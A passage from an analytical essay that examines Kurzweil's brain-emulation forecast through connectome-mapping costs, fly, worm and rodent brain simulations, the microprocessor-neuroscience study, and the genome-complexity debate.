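Even an 84-fold improvement would leave a lot of proofreading. Schons gives PATHFINDER's rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If this means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years, which is 85 times the labour in the male fly map. At $10 an hour, this would cost $74 million, but Wellcome's figures for proofreading work out to $35 to $105 an hour, or $70,000 to $210,000 a year.

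The estimates can be combined to show what it would take to bring the price of a mouse map down to $100 million:

| Step | Wellcome's estimate | With the claimed savings | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $20–30 million | 10-fold (Payne) |
| Alignment and tracing | $800 million | $8–80 million | 10- to 100-fold (Payne) |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $83–250 million | 84-fold (PATHFINDER) |
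| Total | $8–22 billion | $111–360 million | |

A mouse map would therefore cost around $100 million only if all three savings work at the scale of a whole brain and the most favourable figures are correct. Schons opens his essay with the $100 million figure, but later expects the first map to cost "low hundreds of millions" even if proofreading is almost entirely automated. The table supports the later figure. It also adds up savings from methods that nobody has combined. Google's team tested PATHFINDER on electron microscope images, but Payne's savings rely on light microscopes.

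PATHFINDER and RoboEM both depend on advances in AI, which complicates Kurzweil's argument. Hopes of making the scans affordable now rest on more capable AI. If the cost of wiring maps falls rapidly in the next few years, progress in AI will be part of the reason, so the fall can't also count as independent evidence that such progress is coming.

### One dollar per neuron by 2030

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* includes a projection that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030. To fall from $100 in 2025 to $1 in 2030, the cost would have to halve about every nine months, seven times as fast as the average since 1986. At that average rate, it would reach $1 in about 2060.

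The projection for mouse neurons is even more ambitious, because the cost would have to halve every six months, starting from Schons's $1,000 for proofreading. Even the cost of DNA sequencing, Kurzweil's favourite comparison, has halved only about every 14 months since 2005.

The projection could still be right. A trend based on hand tracing is a poor guide to what happens after software takes over, and if proofreading is nearly the whole cost, a single 84-fold improvement in it would supply most of the required 100-fold fall. But that saving can happen only once. After proofreading becomes almost free, further falls in cost will depend on how quickly imaging and tissue preparation improve.

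At $1 per neuron, a mouse map would cost $70 million. Funders seem willing to pay for at least part of one. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health launched a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. A programme on that timetable would not need the cost to fall to $1 per neuron by 2030, since even $10 per neuron would bring a mouse map down to $700 million.

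### What a human brain would cost

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 2,400 times the volume. Schons multiplied his mouse estimate by 1,000 and got about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each later one. He assumed today's prices for microscopes and storage, and almost fully automated proofreading. The amount of imaging depends on volume, so 2,400 would be a better multiplier for that part of the cost.

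Imaging can also be estimated in microscope-years, the number of years one microscope would need to image the whole brain. The multibeam figure below scales up Zanichelli and colleagues' 20 microscopes running for four years, and the other figures come from Collins and colleagues. The last column is the price of enough microscopes to finish in ten years.

| Method | Microscope-years | Price per microscope | Microscopes for a ten-year scan |
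| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electron microscope with 91 beams | 192,000 | about $4 million | $77 billion |
| Electron microscope with one fast-moving beam | 333,000 | $500,000 | $17 billion |
| 24-fold expansion, light microscope | 545,000 | $120,000 | $6.5 billion |
| 4.5-fold expansion, light microscope that dissolves the gel | 11,400 | $300,000 | $340 million |

The $4 million is the price of an older model with 61 beams, so the first total is probably too low. The table also leaves out running costs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that maintaining an advanced electron microscope for three to five years costs about as much as buying it. Over ten years, maintenance would raise the first total to between $230 billion and $330 billion.

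The methods differ enormously mostly because some have been tested much further than others. Researchers have mapped whole fly brains with electron microscopes, while the cheapest method in the table is a hypothetical combination. The version of expansion microscopy that has produced traceable neurons would take more than 900,000 microscope-years.

Neurons can make the protein tags that serve as barcodes only while they are alive, so mapping a human brain this way would require doctors to infect most of a living person's neurons with engineered viruses. AI tracing doesn't require this, so it is the more plausible way to automate proofreading for human brains.

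Proofreading a map of a whole human brain by hand would be infeasible. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron in a cubic-millimetre sample of human cortex, and had finished only 104 of about 16,000 cells when the map was released. At that pace, correcting all 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years, and would cost $3 trillion even at $10 an hour.

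Much of this cost, including tracing, should fall as computing and AI improve. Scaled up to a human brain, Wellcome's price for tracing and aligning a mouse brain comes to $1.9 trillion. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 16 months, as in Kurzweil's recent figures, that cost would drop to about $2 billion in 13 years, even without better software.

Storage is already close to affordable. Collins and colleagues calculated that the raw images of a human brain, with 18-nanometre voxels, would fill $2.3 billion worth of hard disks at 2023 prices. Finer voxels would need several times more storage, but Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that compresses such images up to 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. They also found that existing technology could move the data from the microscopes to the computers if the images were compressed.

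The rest of the work is physical. Technicians have to preserve a brain with a volume of about 1.2 litres, cut it up without losing tissue between the pieces, stain it and pass every part under a microscope. With electron microscopy, 200 slicing machines with wide blades would take more than 11 years just to cut the sections. Expanding the tissue 24-fold in each dimension would swell the brain to about 16,600 litres of gel, and a 4.5-fold expansion would still produce 109 litres. Schons expects AI to speed up parts of this process, but he points out that chemistry and physics limit how fast the physical steps can go.

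More money can shorten a scan, because thousands of microscopes can image different pieces of a preserved brain at the same time. Better engineering can also make the microscopes faster and cheaper, as it has before. But cheaper computing does little to reduce the cost of imaging. Even if tracing, storage and proofreading became free, a ten-year scan of one human brain with today's electron microscopes would still require at least $17 billion of equipment.

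## Working models built from brain maps

Kurzweil assumed that working models soon follow good brain data, but he didn't measure the delay. Wiring maps of the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly now allow a rough estimate, and the delay differs greatly between the two. Scientists have had a map of the worm since 1986, but their best simulations still reproduce only a few of its movements. A fruit fly model that correctly predicts some behaviour came out in 2024, the same year as the finished map of the female fly's brain.

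### Worm models after four decades

The 1986 map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, but not how strongly each one acts or how each neuron responds to its inputs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, modellers have filled these gaps with estimates ever since. OpenWorm, a community project begun in 2011, had to infer the properties of many of the worm's ion channels (pores that control a neuron's voltage) from other species. Its simulated worm can crawl, but signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so it can't react to its surroundings.

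BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, added that feedback. Its developers simulated 136 neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel. They checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings and set the properties of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They also used software to adjust the synapses until the correlations between simulated neurons resembled those in calcium recordings. Even after this tuning, the match was loose, with a mean squared error of 0.076. A typical correlation was therefore off by about 0.28 (the square root of 0.076) on a scale from −1 to 1.

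The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. But the model omits more than half of the worm's neurons and covers no other behaviour. Real worms also sleep, change how they search when food disappears, and learn to avoid smells they associate with harm. No worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides, which the animal relies on heavily.

Another team ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The error fell steadily as the team added data, and from that trend they estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the networks would predict only neural activity, without connecting it to what the worm senses or does.

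### Predicting activity in zebrafish

Researchers have plenty of brain recordings from larval zebrafish but no finished wiring map. The team that filmed 70,000 neurons in one fish turned two hours of the recording into a benchmark called ZAPBench. A program receives a stretch of the fish's brain activity and predicts what comes next. Its score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between predicted and measured brightness. The fish experienced nine situations, such as flashing lights and moving patterns, and one is kept out of the training data entirely to test whether programs can generalise.

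One of the entries predicts the raw three-dimensional video instead of each neuron's signal. It beat the neuron-by-neuron programs when both were given only a short stretch of activity, but did about as well as they did when both were given more. In the situation it hadn't been trained on, it generalised better one step (about a second) ahead than over longer periods. Training it first on two other fish didn't help. These programs don't use the wiring, but the benchmark could become much more informative once the map of the same fish is ready, because researchers can then test whether adding the wiring improves the predictions.

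A smaller zebrafish model suggests that it might. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons in a part of the brainstem that helps hold the eyes steady. They set the strength of each connection to its share of the receiving neuron's incoming synapses, and used earlier experiments to decide which neurons excite and which inhibit. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

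### A fly brain with one fitted number

The best evidence for Kurzweil's premise comes from Philip Shiu and colleagues, who modelled almost the whole brain of an adult fruit fly in 2024. They built the model in five steps:

1. They took more than 127,400 neurons and their 50 million synapses from the map by Dorkenwald and colleagues.
2. They used software predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. Acetylcholine excites, while GABA and glutamate inhibit. They also treated dopamine, serotonin and octopamine as exciting.
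3. They set the strength of the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j* to *wᵢⱼ* = *W* × *sᵢ* × *nᵢⱼ*, where *nᵢⱼ* is the number of synapses, *sᵢ* is +1 or −1, and *W* is the same for the whole brain.
4. They simulated each neuron with a standard simplification called leaky integrate-and-fire. Its voltage *u* follows τ d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*₀) + *I*, so input *I* pushes the voltage up or down and it drifts back to its resting value *u*₀ at a speed set by τ. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and resets.
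5. They chose *W* so that making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second drove a motor neuron called MN9, which helps to extend the fly's mouthparts, at about 80% of its maximum rate.

*W* was the only number they fitted. The other electrical properties came from earlier experiments and models.

They then activated taste or touch neurons in the model and observed which other neurons fired, or silenced neurons to see which ones mattered. They compared the results with real flies, in which they could record, silence or activate the same cells. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, about 149 of 164 predictions (91%) were correct. One new prediction was that a little-studied group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. Another team used the model to find circuits that make a walking fly stop.

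Shiu also co-wrote the Zanichelli survey, so its favourable account isn't independent. The result is still impressive. The model has 50 million synapses but only one fitted number, so Shiu and colleagues could do little to force a match. The tests on grooming are especially convincing, since the team tuned the model on feeding.

However, the percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. If most of the tested neurons had no effect on a behaviour, a program that always predicted "no effect" would also score well. Feeding and grooming are also short reflexes that biologists had already studied in detail. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation of a full fly brain has yet reproduced this background activity.

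Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fly's visual system. They used wiring data to connect about 45,000 simulated neurons, gave neurons of the same type the same properties, and trained the network to detect motion in film clips. The simulated neurons developed responses that biologists had already measured in flies, such as a stronger response to movement in one direction. The results depended strongly on correct wiring and on knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit.

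### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to groom, and then eats. The Decoder's headline was *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. In an announcement reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon attributed the behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

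Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team, which includes Shiu, connected his brain model to an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model updates, and the program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body. Virtual dust, for example, activates touch neurons in the antennae, and their signals spread through the brain model to neurons that trigger grooming.

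Separate controllers, which the team trained to imitate real flies, move the simulated fly's legs. The brain model only sets which behaviour the controllers perform, how fast the fly walks and which way it turns, which Eon compares to using the steering wheel and accelerator of a car. The team chose by hand how much a given firing rate should change the fly's speed or direction. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands out of the brain, and Eon uses only a handful. The simulated fly's vision is also "decorative", because signals from the eyes enter the brain model but have little effect on behaviour.

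In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a blogger who isn't a neuroscientist describes trying to rebuild the system. The blogger had hoped that tasting sugar drove the fly forward, which would have looked like a decision to approach food, and was disappointed to find that it didn't.

Some coverage overstates the role of the wiring. Eon's embodied fly used trained walking controllers, and Shiu's earlier tests found 91% accuracy for the brain model without a body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an investor's blog post, wrongly claims that Eon didn't train anything on fly behaviour and that the embodied fly was 91% accurate.

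A simulated fly can be lifelike without a brain map. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes what the research campus considers the most realistic simulated fly so far. It walks, flies and steers by sight, controlled by an artificial neural network trained to copy recordings of real flies. Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that a simulated brain works like the original, and Shiu's experiments on individual neurons are a much better test.

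The September 2026 map of a male fly could let modellers replace Eon's trained controllers, because it includes the nerve cord, which has the circuits that move the legs. So far the simulations made from it are mostly stunts. Nexithon Technologies reports that within days, hobbyists had used all 166,700 neurons to control characters in Minecraft, Doom and Mario 64. This shows that outsiders can download and run the map, but game characters lack a fly's muscles, so the hobbyists had to decide which neurons control which movements.

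### Simulations of rodent cortex

The Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram started in Switzerland in 2005, tried to simulate rat cortex without a wiring map. The team placed neurons of 60 types at the densities measured in real tissue and gave them branches copied from real cells. The software connected neurons wherever their branches came close enough, then removed connections until the number of synapses was realistic. The largest recent version has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

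Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model's spontaneous activity was comparable to that of living animals, and that it responded realistically to simulated whisker movements. But the model represents a part of the cortex outside the main whisker area, so the whisker test used data from a different region. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the method produces a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense". Two brains can have the same average number of connections between each pair of cell types and still contain different circuits. These differences matter most for memories and skills, which probably depend on particular connections.

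Markram also led the early years of the Human Brain Project, a European Union programme that ran from 2013 to 2023 and originally aimed to simulate a whole human brain. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow scope. After a reorganisation, it focused more on brain atlases, databases and software, and ended without producing the simulation. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) reread a 2014 book of essays, many by people planning or running large neuroscience projects. He concluded, among other things, that governance and a clear vision matter, and that their quality can be visible early.

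The Allen Institute in Seattle chose a smaller target and used more data from the circuit it was modelling. Its 2020 model of a column of mouse visual cortex has about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, together 0.3% of the neurons in a mouse brain. The team adjusted the connections until the firing rates matched recordings from real mice. The model made several predictions about how the visual cortex is wired, and other researchers confirmed some of them. A later study found that matching firing rates hadn't been enough to get the connections right. The model didn't reproduce the pattern of electrical currents across the layers of the cortex, and the study fixed this by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas.

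The most accurate predictions may come from models that don't use wiring. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, a neural network that predicts how individual neurons respond to new videos. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the team used 900 minutes of recordings of about 67,000 neurons. The team trained one shared network on eight mice and then only had to fit its input and output stages to each new animal. Unlike the zebrafish programs, this model benefited from combining data across individuals.

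### Human-sized simulations

A team using Japan's K supercomputer has already simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, a number on the scale of the whole human brain. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time, so a second of activity took almost ten minutes. It produced roughly realistic firing rates during a reflex that moves the eyes. But the team had no wiring map, so it drew the connections at random, using probabilities from anatomical studies.

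A second simulation, the Digital Twin Brain, has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron. Estimates for a real human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, or 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron. The simulation's developers used MRI scans with 3-millimetre voxels to estimate how likely neurons in one part of the brain are to connect to those in another. A 1.2-litre brain contains about 44,000 such voxels, so each covers almost 2 million neurons on average. The scans can't show which of these neurons connect to each other.

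Zanichelli and colleagues describe most human-scale simulations as feasibility studies, which test whether a supercomputer can handle a network that large. These simulations are evidence of progress in computing, but they don't show that researchers can turn scans of a human brain into a model that works like one.

### Stanford's plan for a human digital twin

Stanford University announced a more data-driven approach, the Digital Brain Project, in November 2026. The project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, about 140 hours each, and train an AI model on them, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are paying for it, and Stanford hasn't disclosed the amount.

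Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes how researchers will record volunteers doing things like watching videos and describing what they saw. They will use a 7-tesla fMRI scanner to show where brain activity occurs to within about a millimetre. In separate sessions, they will use magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce, to show when activity occurs to within milliseconds. The paper proposes that a model required to match both kinds of data, along with people's behaviour, could achieve a resolution "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings".

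This would largely solve the problem with Kurzweil's resolution curve, since software would supply the detail that scanners can't capture. But there is good reason to doubt this hypothesis. A millimetre voxel averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, and countless different patterns have the same average. The model could narrow down the possible patterns, but researchers would need recordings from inside human brains to check whether its prediction was correct. Such recordings are rare. In one study of surgical patients, each probe picked up at most about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

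The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and scientifically useful. A second Transmitter article, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses help explain how brains work.

The term "digital twin" may also be an overstatement. In the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, the AI researcher Ruohan Zhang argues that a true twin represents a specific person and keeps receiving data from that person's brain. By this standard, a general model trained on 100 people would not be a twin of any of them.

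### What a wiring map leaves out

Even a perfect map made with an electron microscope would lack much of what a model needs.

One missing item is the strength of each synapse. Shiu and colleagues assumed that all synapses are equally strong, so a neuron with twice as many synapses onto another has twice the influence. The assumption works well enough for feeding and grooming, but real synapses vary in strength.

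The effect of a neurotransmitter also depends on the receiving neuron's receptors, and electron microscope images show little of this chemistry. Glutamate usually excites neurons in the mammalian cortex, for example, but Shiu and colleagues treated it as inhibitory in their fly model. Maps also often miss gap junctions, the channels through which some neurons pass electrical signals directly to each other, and the fly model leaves them out.

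Other chemicals change how a whole circuit behaves. A hungry fly and a full one can respond differently to the same taste, even if their wiring is identical. In the worm, researchers have found 461 pairings between neuropeptides and the receptors they activate. These chemicals can drift to neurons that have no synapse with the neuron that released them, which helps explain why signals in the worm often don't follow its wiring map.

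A map also shows the brain at only one moment. To simulate learning, modellers need the rules by which synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear, and they can't get these from a single image. Shiu's model has no such rules, so neither it nor Eon's fly can learn. Individual differences are another problem. In worms of the same age and sex, up to 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between animals, and nobody knows how many of these differences matter.

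Better scanning could supply some of the missing chemical information. Using expansion microscopy, one team stained more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain. But studying how synapses change requires experiments on living animals.

### Why recordings don't settle the rest

Modellers can try to work out the missing numbers from recordings of neural activity, but several sets of numbers often fit equally well. Suppose neurons A and B influence neuron C, so that C's activity is *w*₁A + *w*₂B. If A and B always fire together at the same rate, modellers can determine only the sum of the two weights from the recording. If the sum is 1, the weights could be 0.5 and 0.5, or 1 and 0, or 3 and −2. All three models reproduce the recording perfectly, even though B inhibits C only in the last one.

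A longer recording won't help distinguish the three models unless A and B sometimes fire separately. But the models predict different results if an experimenter silences A. C's activity falls to half its former level in the first model, to zero in the second, and below zero in the third. This is why models that match existing recordings can fail when conditions change, and why Zanichelli and colleagues want many more experiments that activate or silence specific neurons.

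Wiring maps make such experiments more manageable. A fly brain with 140,000 neurons has almost 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test, but only about 0.01% of them, or about 2 million, share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) proposed using the map to test only those pairs when measuring how strongly neurons affect each other. The shortcut assumes that neurons have little direct influence on each other without a shared synapse, so it would miss neuropeptide signals.

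In 2023, researchers proposed activating or silencing each of the worm's neurons and measuring the effects, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. A zebrafish stays a larva for only a few weeks, which is too short a time to test every neuron in one animal.

### How quickly models might follow

The fly results give good reason to expect faster progress than the worm's history suggests. Modellers now have better maps, software that predicts neurotransmitters, and tools for activating or silencing chosen cells. In May 2026, the Allen Institute reported estimates that full emulations of a zebrafish or fruit fly brain could be three to eight years away, and that a human one could be a few decades away. These estimates come from people working on brain emulation, including someone at the institute who co-wrote the Zanichelli survey, so they may be optimistic.

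A timetable of three to eight years from 2026 would put a complete emulation of a fly between 2029 and 2034, about when Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test using principles from the human brain. He expected researchers to have working models of several hundred human brain regions by then, though his forecast didn't require a complete emulation.

How quickly the fly model could be built also depended on knowledge that didn't come from the map. Biologists had spent decades finding out which neurons detect sugar and which move the mouthparts, so Shiu and colleagues knew where to put signals in and what should come out. Kurzweil's best example, the hearing system, has a similar advantage, but brain regions far from the senses and muscles don't.

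## Whether more brain data bring understanding

Kurzweil's 2029 date requires researchers to turn brain data into principles that engineers can use, and he thought the main obstacle was poor data. He compared brain scanners to magnetic sensors placed around an unknown computer, which would reveal little about how it works. Lights connected to its registers, which hold the numbers it is working on, would reveal only a little more, because they would flicker quickly during some tasks and slowly during others. But fast probes in the circuits, he wrote, would let researchers follow the information as it changed, as engineers do when they reverse engineer a competitor's product.

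However, those engineers know what a register is, and they expect to find circuits that add numbers. Neuroscientists have no such list of parts for the brain. The comparison doesn't show whether good probes would be enough for somebody who had never heard of a computer.

### A microprocessor with complete data

Jonas and Kording (2017) came close to testing whether more brain data bring understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a computer chip to see whether the results would lead them to the explanation that engineers already have.

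The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier team had photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors (electronic switches). The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes per second. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for 10 simulated seconds each and treated the games as three behaviours of an animal. They had a perfect wiring map, a complete record of activity and the ability to disable any part, a combination nobody has for a real brain.

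They also knew the right answer. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers. The adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. A successful analysis would point towards this hierarchy, but none of the seven did:

| Method | What it found | Why it fell short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as those that store a value | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
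| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needs | None is specialised for a game |
| Compare each transistor's switching with screen brightness | A few strong relationships | The transistors shown don't directly control brightness |
| Measure correlations among 64 transistors | Weak in pairs, strong across the group, as in real neurons | The pattern doesn't reveal how they interact |
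| Average the activity of each region | Rhythms similar to those in brain recordings | The rhythms are side effects of the computation |
| Test which regions predict each other's activity | Some real influences | It missed one influence and reported a false one |
| Summarise all the activity with six signals | Matches to the chip's clock and memory signals | These say little about how it processes information |

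Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each of three games could still draw its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. About 200 others stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. Those 186 perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that happened to matter for only one game, but a neuroscientist who didn't know the chip might conclude that they included "Donkey Kong transistors". The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but not what those transistors do.

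The brightness test resembles Hubel and Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex, in which they showed an animal patterns and recorded which neurons responded. Their results led to useful principles, but on the chip the same approach produced misleading relationships, probably because brightness and switching both changed between stages of the game. Researchers need further experiments to tell whether such measurements reflect a principle or a coincidence.

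The test of influence between regions uses a method called Granger causality. It compares two predictions of a region's activity *Y*, one from its own past and one that adds the past of another region, *X*:

*Yₜ* = Σ *aₖYₜ₋ₖ* + error

*Yₜ* = Σ *aₖYₜ₋ₖ* + Σ *bₖXₜ₋ₖ* + error

The method treats *X* as influencing *Y* if the second prediction is better. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction, and for Donkey Kong it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Jonas and Kording could tell the true findings from the false ones only because they already knew how the chip works.

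Prior knowledge also helped the researchers interpret the six summary signals. They compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew, and found that some of the six matched the clock signal. Someone who didn't know that processors have clocks would have seen a regular pulse and had to guess whether it mattered.

### How far the result applies to brains

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain, unlike a microprocessor, evolved, that it does far more in parallel, and that a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. But many of the differences between the two should make the chip easier to understand. The chip has a few thousand identical parts that behave predictably, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron that behave partly at random. If a method fails on the chip, researchers need a specific reason to trust it on the brain.

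Some neurons in animals have specialised jobs, whereas no transistor in the chip belongs to a particular game, because designers built the chip to run any program. Experiments by Shiu and colleagues on a fly's taste neurons, for example, were a good guide to what those cells do. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling a single neuron can markedly affect a worm's or a fly's behaviour. They also think it arguably makes more sense to study what individual neurons respond to than to do the same with transistors, because brain areas are more specialised. But they warn that this may be an illusion, since neurons within one area often respond in very different ways.

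The choice of programs also made the test harder. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the recordings cover only their startup. A program that only added numbers would have made the adder much easier to find. Jonas and Kording chose games because neuroscientists can't make a brain perform only one computation either. Even a simple laboratory task requires an animal to pay attention, sense something and move.

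Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out a more basic difference, that nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's. If it doesn't, Jonas and Kording tested the methods on a task that neuroscience doesn't face. This wouldn't help Kurzweil much, though, because a brain without a hierarchy might also lack a compact set of principles for engineers to borrow.

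Shiu and colleagues also disabled parts of their fly simulation, but they had more success in working out what the parts do. They studied one behaviour at a time and already knew its inputs and outputs. This fits two of Jonas and Kording's three recommendations for understanding the chip, which were to isolate a single computation and to start with a better theory of what to look for. The third was to develop methods that search explicitly for hierarchies.

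The chip experiment is strong evidence that complete data don't automatically produce understanding, but it doesn't show that the data are useless or that neuroscience will fail. Jonas and Kording wrote that neuroscientists "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking", which allows for better approaches. Jonas similarly writes on his website, in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, that the goal is to highlight some deficiencies of current techniques. The date in Kurzweil's forecast therefore depends on progress in theory and analysis as well as in scanning, and he had no curve for the first two.

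### What the size of the genome implies

Another reason Kurzweil thought researchers could understand the brain was that the instructions for building one are short. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which takes 2 bits to record because there are four possibilities. That comes to 6 billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetition, and Kurzweil estimated that compression would reduce it to between 30 and 100 million bytes, less than the program file for Microsoft Word.

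He checked this by counting genes. About 26,000 genes with 3,000 useful base pairs each would take 20 million bytes, which compression would reduce to about 12 million. He added another 12 million for the rest of the genome, for a total of 24 million. He estimated that an adult brain contains 10¹⁸ bits of information, about a billion times more than the genome, and attributed the difference to what the brain picks up from the world.

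The argument became notorious in August 2010, after the press reported a talk in which Kurzweil said that the genome compresses to 50 million bytes and that about half of that, equivalent to a million lines of code, describes the brain. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist PZ Myers replied that the brain's program is the whole process of development, in which billions of cells influence one another, and that the genome is more like data.

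One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein with 184 amino acids. Its code takes 552 base pairs, or 138 bytes before compression. But nobody could tell from those bytes alone that the protein helps to control how cells multiply. Biologists discovered this by altering proteins in the same pathway and measuring what happened to the others. Myers added that nobody could yet calculate even a protein's folded shape from its sequence. AI now routinely predicts the shapes of many proteins, but knowing a protein's shape is still far from knowing everything it does in a living brain.

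Kurzweil answered that Myers had misunderstood him. He had predicted that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one, and he wasn't proposing to work them out from DNA. He argued only that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He added that the brain is highly repetitive. By his count, the cerebellum repeats one module, made of four types of neuron, about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

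In his second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) compared this to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that all the software it runs must be simple. He also objected that the repeated neurons aren't identical. The cortex's pyramidal neurons share a recognisable shape, but each has its own branches and connections, and these differences matter.

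The neurologist Steven Novella thought Myers was too harsh but mostly right (*Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, The NESS, 2010). He argued that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language. He accepted that Kurzweil's point about repetition might hold for the primary visual cortex, where neurons form a grid that matches the field of view. But he thought this was one of the easiest regions to understand, and that regions for abstract thought have no such obvious layout.

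Kurzweil is right about the limit itself. Suppose that a brain *B* is the result of a genome *G*, outside influences *E*, and a fixed process of development *f*, which includes the chemistry and the machinery of the egg cell:

*B* = *f*(*G*, *E*)

A description of *G*, *E* and *f* is then also a complete description of *B*. Interactions between cells in the embryo can make the brain look much more complicated, but they don't lengthen this description unless they bring in chance events or information from outside. In Myers's comparison, the software comes from outside the chip, so it corresponds to *E*, which Kurzweil had excluded. Novella's objection is better, because it shows that the limit applies only to the inherited instructions and not to any working brain.

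But short instructions can be very hard to understand. Kurzweil's own book discusses an extreme example called Rule 110, which colours a row of cells black or white. Each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations, so the whole rule takes 8 bits. Yet with the right starting pattern, a row of cells that follows this rule can perform any computation that a computer can. In an endnote, Kurzweil wrote that the only way to find out what such systems will do is to run them.

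Knowing the maximum length of the instructions also doesn't help much with finding them. Kurzweil's estimate of 25 million bytes equals 200 million bits, which allows 2^200,000,000 different sequences. Researchers can read the right sequence from DNA, but as Myers pointed out, they can't translate it into a description of how the brain learns.

If the inherited design is small and most of an adult's knowledge comes from experience, engineers might need only a fairly short learning program and a lot of training data to build AI. This agrees with Bostrom's guess that the brain uses very few learning rules. But it supports training AI at least as much as scanning brains, since engineers could find a learning program that works but is different from the brain's.

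### The complexity brake

In October 2011, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had paid for large-scale brain research through the institute that produced the Allen Brain Atlas, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a broader case against Kurzweil in MIT Technology Review. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get it: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the first was unlikely by 2045 because scientific progress would have to speed up massively.

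Allen and Greaves expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress. The economist Arnold Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their explanation that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. They thought the brain would be an especially bad case because evolution has shaped every structure for a particular purpose, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. According to The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they also argued that the more closely neuroscientists look at neurons, the more variation they find between them.

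Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book, two of which bear directly on the complexity brake.

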